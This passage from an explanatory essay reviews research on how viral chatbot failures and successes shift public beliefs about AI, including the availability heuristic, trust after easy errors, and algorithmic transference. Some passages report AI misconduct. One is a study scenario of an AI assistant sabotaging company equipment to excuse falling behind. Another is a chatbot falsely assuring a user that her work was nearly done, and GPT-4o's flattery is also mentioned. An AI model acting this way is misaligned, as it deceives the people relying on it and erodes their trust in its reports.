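The repair of GPT-4o was similarly incomplete. OpenAI withdrew the update that users were mocking and restored an earlier version of the same model. Posts about emotional reliance had been rising for almost a year by then, but people who valued ChatGPT's support had little reason to demand a repair. The outrage did help draw attention to these users. In its account of the update, OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and it promised to make such use a larger part of its safety work.

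Public pressure can also lead investigators to faults that nobody was complaining about. Ofcom opened its case against X because of the reports about Grok. According to Digital Policy Alert, the regulator then planned an audit using its own accounts and devices, which doesn't depend on users noticing faults or posting about them. During the wider investigation, Ofcom found that some account holders could see pornography on X without proving they were adults. The problem arose only under specific conditions and wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed it immediately after Ofcom raised it.

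## How do viral failures change what people believe about AI?

Most people who see a viral failure don't investigate it, but it may change how often they think chatbots go wrong. No published study seems to have measured this directly by comparing how many viral failures people have seen with how often they think chatbots fail. The evidence for a link is indirect and comes from experiments on memory, easy mistakes and blame. Some of these suggest that a few vivid cases can shift beliefs substantially, but there is also evidence that many people trust chatbots too much and keep using them after serious errors.

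### Famous names and causes of death

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this shortcut the availability heuristic in *Availability* (1973). It usually works, because common things tend to be easier to remember, but it fails when examples are memorable for some other reason.

In one of their experiments, participants heard a list of 39 names. Each list had 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 people who judged whether the list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other participants tried to recall the names, and on average remembered 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones. Famous names made up 49% of the list but 59% of the names people remembered.

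These participants had heard every name, so selection bias can't explain their mistake. Viral examples are already an unrepresentative sample, and the viewer's memory can then skew it further. Someone who has seen ten hostile replies and ten wrong dates will probably remember more of the hostile replies.

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) reports similar errors in people's judgments about 41 causes of death in the United States. Four in five people thought that accidents killed more people than strokes, although strokes killed nearly twice as many. In another part of the study, the typical estimate was about 560 deaths a year from tornadoes (the true figure was 90) and about 500 from asthma (the true figure was nearly 1,900).

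Some of these errors would occur without vividness, because people who don't know a number tend to guess somewhere in the middle, and so overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. But this doesn't explain why they ranked tornadoes above asthma, which killed 20 times as many people. News coverage is a more likely explanation. *Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death* (Combs and Slovic, 1979) found that two American newspapers printed about three times as many articles about homicide as about disease, although disease killed about 100 times as many people. People also tended to overestimate deaths from the causes that the newspapers covered heavily. This doesn't prove that the coverage misled them, because editors and readers may find the same deaths interesting.

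If the same thing happens with chatbots, people probably overestimate how often they have hostile outbursts and underestimate how often they give dull wrong answers. This prediction is reasonable but untested.

### What an easy mistake seems to prove

In 2024, many people posted screenshots of ChatGPT saying that "strawberry" contains two "r"s. The mistake was memorable, and it seemed to show how capable the program was, because any seven-year-old who can spell the word can count its letters. People who see such a mistake naturally wonder why anyone would trust the same program with a contract.

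Language models have miscounted the letters in "strawberry" because they process text in chunks called tokens, which often contain several letters, so they don't receive the word as ten separate letters. This makes counting letters much harder for a model than for a child, but it has little to do with whether the model can summarise a contract.

Since late 2024, leading models that work through a problem before answering have usually counted the r's in "strawberry" correctly. This success is weak evidence about other words, because the question is so famous that companies may have trained their models on it. The viral video of ChatGPT miscounting the letter "e" in September 2026 shows that the fault has not completely disappeared.

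When a person fails an easy problem, the failure is good evidence of low ability. Suppose half of a class are strong students, who fail an easy problem 1% of the time, and half are weak students, who fail it 20% of the time. If a random student fails it, the chance that the student is weak rises from 50% to about 95%. On a hard problem that strong students fail 50% of the time and weak students fail 90% of the time, a failure raises the chance only to 64%. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot only if the problems that are hard for people are also hard for the chatbot.

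Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people reason about chatbots in this way. They gave 414 multiple-choice maths problems from international school tests to adults and to the version of ChatGPT available in August 2023. ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, so how hard people found a problem barely predicted whether ChatGPT would solve it.

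In the main experiment, 911 people tried some of the problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. The average estimate fell from around 90% for the easiest problems to 65% for the hardest. Participants then saw ChatGPT's real answer to one problem and revised their estimate for a different one. A failure lowered their estimate more if the problem was easy for humans, and a success raised it more if the problem was hard.

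Dreyfuss and Raux estimated that for each percentage point harder a problem was for humans, the revision in people's estimate of ChatGPT changed by 0.076 points after a failure and 0.164 points after a success. The hard problems that ChatGPT failed were about 68 points harder than the easy ones, so failing an easy problem lowered the estimate by about 5 points more than failing a hard one (0.076 × 68). The hard problems it solved were about 80 points harder than the easy ones, so solving a hard problem raised the estimate by about 13 points more than solving an easy one (0.164 × 80).

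An extra 5 points is a modest penalty for one easy mistake, though a viewer who sees a dozen such mistakes might lower their estimate much further. People also had little information about which tasks are hard for ChatGPT, so using human difficulty as a guide was not necessarily foolish, which is why Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call it a bias. In *AI just keeps guessing* (2025), a study of children using visual puzzles to learn about AI, the children also expected AI to solve the puzzles they found easy and were surprised when it failed.

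### A parenting chatbot's wrong answers

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran an experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to an answer that people have already checked. When it fails, it usually gives a good answer to a different question.

The researchers looked for pairs of real failures that parents rated as equally useless but not equally strange. In one pair, the user wanted to know which brand of car seat to buy. One answer explained where in the car to install the seat, and the other discussed brands of baby food. Neither answer helped, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake.

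The 905 participants had children, were expecting them, or were trying to have them. Each saw three useful answers followed by two useless ones. For about half the participants, the useless answers were understandable mistakes, and for the rest they were strange ones. Strange mistakes reduced participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than understandable ones did, and their trust in Dewey by 75% more. At the end, participants could choose a link to Dewey or to a collection of parenting articles. Among those who had seen understandable mistakes, 49% chose Dewey's link, compared with 39% of those who had seen strange ones.

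This experiment is the closest to seeing a viral failure. Participants read other people's conversations with Dewey, which someone else had chosen. Two of the five were failures, although most of Dewey's answers are useful. The experiment suggests that a strange failure damages trust more than an ordinary one, even when both leave the user equally badly off. People also prefer to post strange failures.

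The evidence that this changes what people later do is weaker. Within three weeks, 3.3% of the participants who saw understandable mistakes had used Dewey, compared with 1.3% of those who saw strange ones. That is about 15 people compared with 6, so a few people deciding differently could have closed the gap.

### When easy errors made little difference

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, predicted that errors on easy tasks would put people off using an AI tool, but their experiment did not confirm this. They preregistered the experiment, recording their predictions and methods before collecting data. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed at one, three or five of the ten, on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most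 complex for others.

Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves. They would earn 50 cents whenever it drew the right diagram, so a higher bid meant more confidence in it.

| What participants had seen | Average bid |
|---|---|
| One error in ten | 27 cents |
| Three errors in ten | 24 cents |
| Five errors in ten | 21 cents |
| Errors on easy diagrams | 23 cents |
| Errors on hard diagrams | 25 cents |

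More errors clearly led to lower bids. Bids were slightly lower after easy errors than after hard ones, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about five cents or more, so it could easily have missed a real effect of one or two cents.

The bids also varied surprisingly little with the error rate. If the tool kept failing as often as it had in the demonstration, a chance to use it would be worth 45 cents at a 10% error rate and 25 cents at 50%. The average bid fell by only six cents, not 20. Participants may have doubted their own ability to describe the diagrams, which would lower the bids at every error rate. Still, they do not seem inclined to abandon a tool after a few mistakes.

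The result doesn't necessarily contradict Dreyfuss and Raux. Their maths experiment showed people one answer, whereas Anthis and colleagues showed ten attempts and then the percentage of errors. People who know how often a tool fails have less need to guess its ability from the kind of mistake it makes. The failures also followed a simple pattern, and Anthis and colleagues suggest that users may accept a tool with strange weaknesses if they can tell what those weaknesses are. A viral screenshot usually provides neither an error rate nor a pattern, so its viewers are more like the participants in the maths experiment.

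The researchers found two hints of the predicted effect. Easy errors lowered participants' general expectations of how useful AI would be to them more than hard errors did. Easy errors may also have reduced bids among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI. If so, a viral failure might most influence people who know little else about the technology. But the second result came from an exploratory analysis, and such results often disappear when retested.

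### Blame that spreads to other AIs

A viral failure may also change what people think of AI systems that had nothing to do with it. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered experiments on this, with 3,724 participants. The examples were mostly government algorithms that calculate benefits or look for fraud, not chatbots.

In one experiment, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care had been cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, as in the real case behind the story, and half read that a person had. Participants then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Two similar experiments, one with a nationally representative sample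 and one with people who worked or had trained in technology, found gaps of about the same size.

These ratings alone don't show that the story caused the gap, because people might have expected more mistakes from algorithms anyway. A later experiment makes that less likely. When participants also read that the states' algorithms had been trained by different contractors and had very little in common, they rated the second algorithm about as likely to fail as a second person. If they had simply disliked algorithms in general, they should still have rated the algorithm as more likely to fail. Longoni and colleagues conclude that people see algorithms as much more alike than people are, so one algorithm's failure seems to reveal more about the others. Participants who knew more about AI were no less prone to generalize in this way.

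In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) studied deliberate wrongdoing. Some participants read about an office assistant, either human or AI, that installed malicious software on company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind, while others read about one that followed the normal procedure. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant's group was to behave immorally. The group was assistants of the same kind in the first experiment, and all AIs or all humans in the second.

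| Group rated | After the wrongdoing | After normal behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 3.93 | 2.74 |
| Human assistants | 3.49 | 2.67 |
| AIs in general | 3.61 | 2.51 |
| Humans in general | 4.15 | 4.05 |

In the first experiment, one bad chatbot damaged the reputation of chatbot assistants in general. One bad human assistant did similar damage to the reputation of human assistants, with no statistically significant difference between the two. In the second experiment, with 684 participants, one AI's behaviour made people think worse of AIs in general, while one person's behaviour barely changed their opinion of humanity.

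Manoli and colleagues describe this as a double standard, but it could partly be ordinary learning. Most people have met thousands of other people but may have used only two chatbots, so one more dishonest human assistant should change their view of humans much less than a dishonest chatbot changes their view of AIs. Participants also thought humans in general were more likely to behave immorally than AIs in general, even after reading about the AI's sabotage.

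Whether people can safely generalise from one chatbot to another depends on why the first one failed. Most language models process text in tokens, so a letter-counting error in one is some evidence about the others. Flattery is similar, because several companies train their models on users' approval. But Grok's sexualised images were largely due to xAI leaving out safeguards, so they are very weak evidence about Claude. A screenshot rarely shows the cause, so viewers can't easily tell which kind of failure they are looking at.

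### Which failures people expect

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 960 Americans about a fictional chatbot called Waso. Each participant read one of 24 scenarios, many based on reported incidents. Half read only what someone wanted to use Waso for and had to suggest what might go wrong. The others also read what went wrong and rated how likely something similar was in real life.

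When people had to think of a failure themselves, they most often mentioned poor output (27.8% of answers) or made-up information (26.7%), both of which users can see for themselves. Few people mentioned malicious use or how companies collect their data.

When people rated failures that the researchers described, they thought misuse by humans was more likely than most chatbot faults. Everyone who read about students using Waso to write their essays rated it very likely. Only one person gave that rating to a scenario, based on a real incident, in which Waso answered a request for a summary with gibberish.

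Li and colleagues suggest that the news may explain these ratings, because misuse was also the most common type of failure in an earlier analysis of publicly reported incidents. But they did not measure what news the participants had seen. People may also think that students often use chatbots to write essays simply because students often do. About 20 people rated each scenario, so the results for individual scenarios are imprecise.

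Few of the roughly 60 participants who used no generative AI reported any past experience with it, good or bad, yet most had a negative opinion of both its abilities and its effects. They must have formed those opinions from something other than their own use. Viral failures are one possible source, as are friends, journalism and moral objections, such as one non-user's complaint that AI is built on stolen work. People who already dislike AI may also pay more attention to its failures, in which case the opinion comes before the screenshots.

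A better study would randomly assign people to see different mixtures of genuine chatbot posts for a few weeks, then ask them how many conversations in a thousand go wrong in specific ways, such as a hostile reply or a false date. Researchers could compare the answers between groups and with measured failure rates, where those exist. Separate questions for each kind of failure would matter because someone could greatly overestimate hostile replies and underestimate false dates but still get the total about right.

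### Users who carry on anyway

People who have used a chatbot a lot can draw on much more than viral examples. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied diaries and interviews they collected between April and June 2025 from 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Even serious errors did little to change how participants used AI if they felt it made them more capable.

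An American business owner, whom the researchers call Rhonda, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly assured her that the work was almost finished, then failed to deliver it ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make it herself. The false assurances made the failure worse, and a screenshot of it might well have spread. Rhonda kept using the chatbot because she believed it had helped her with much more important things, including recognising spiritual abuse and leaving a cult.

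Sal, an American medical student, received investment advice based on an invented figure and noticed only after a long exchange. He laughed it off, telling the researchers, "It isn't supposed to be reliable."

These interviews are good evidence that some people tolerate serious failures, but they can't show how many do. Beacock and colleagues recruited people who used chatbots daily, so the sample excluded anyone who had given up after a bad experience. Several of the researchers also work for Google, which has its own chatbot. And the fact that users stay doesn't prove that chatbots serve them well, since they may feel more capable without being so.

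Personal experience may also make failures seem less alarming, as the severity ratings in the survey of 73 agent users suggested. A daily user and a non-user could therefore draw very different conclusions from the same screenshot.

Many people also trust chatbots too much, despite years of viral failures. In the maths experiment, 43% of the estimates of ChatGPT's chance of solving a problem were exactly 100%, compared with 14% of those for a random person. ChatGPT failed about one problem in five. One participant in the survey by Li and colleagues described AI as "non biased and fact based".

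In the maths experiment, participants' average estimate of ChatGPT's score was 80%, very close to the real score of 82%. They were too confident about easy problems and not confident enough about hard ones, and the errors roughly cancelled out. Asking only for an overall success rate would have made their beliefs look accurate. But people who are too confident about simple tasks could leave wrong answers unchecked.

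### Impressive successes

Successes go viral too, and they can mislead people in the opposite direction. ChatGPT attracted attention in 2023 for passing an exam from a business degree at Wharton, an American business school. A person who can pass that exam can almost certainly do simpler office work, but people who assume the same of ChatGPT may overestimate it, because it could pass the exam and still miscount the letters in "strawberry".

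Viral successes are as unrepresentative as viral failures. Suppose a chatbot solves a famous puzzle in one of 50 attempts, and only the person who got the solution posts about it. Viewers see that success and none of the 49 failures. Companies also have a reason to publicise their products' best results.

A surprising success may change beliefs more than a surprising failure. In the maths experiment, how hard humans find a problem had about twice as much effect on people's revisions after a success as after a failure. But participants always revised their estimate for a hard problem, so a success on another hard problem may have seemed especially relevant to them. The experiment can't separate that explanation from a general tendency to be more impressed by hard successes than disappointed by easy failures.

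Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether this kind of reasoning leads people to rely on AI for the wrong tasks. In an experiment with 117 participants, an AI solved 66% of maths problems, whether easy or hard, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best strategy was to give the hard problems to the AI and the easy ones to a person. Participants practised on 60 problems, seeing after each whether their choice had succeeded, and then made a final decision.

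When the AI had a human name, Morgan, and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants gave it all the problems. When the researchers presented the same AI as a "black box" without human features, only 15% did, and the share who chose the best strategy rose from 55% to 73%. In an earlier, larger sample, participants also overused the black box less, but they were no more likely to choose the best strategy, perhaps because the instructions didn't make it clear enough which problems were hard for people.

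Commercial chatbots are usually much more like Morgan than like the black box, so their users may be especially likely to assume that a chatbot that does something impressive can also be trusted with something simple. Someone who has just watched a chatbot solve a difficult maths problem may not check what it tells them about the notice period in their lease.
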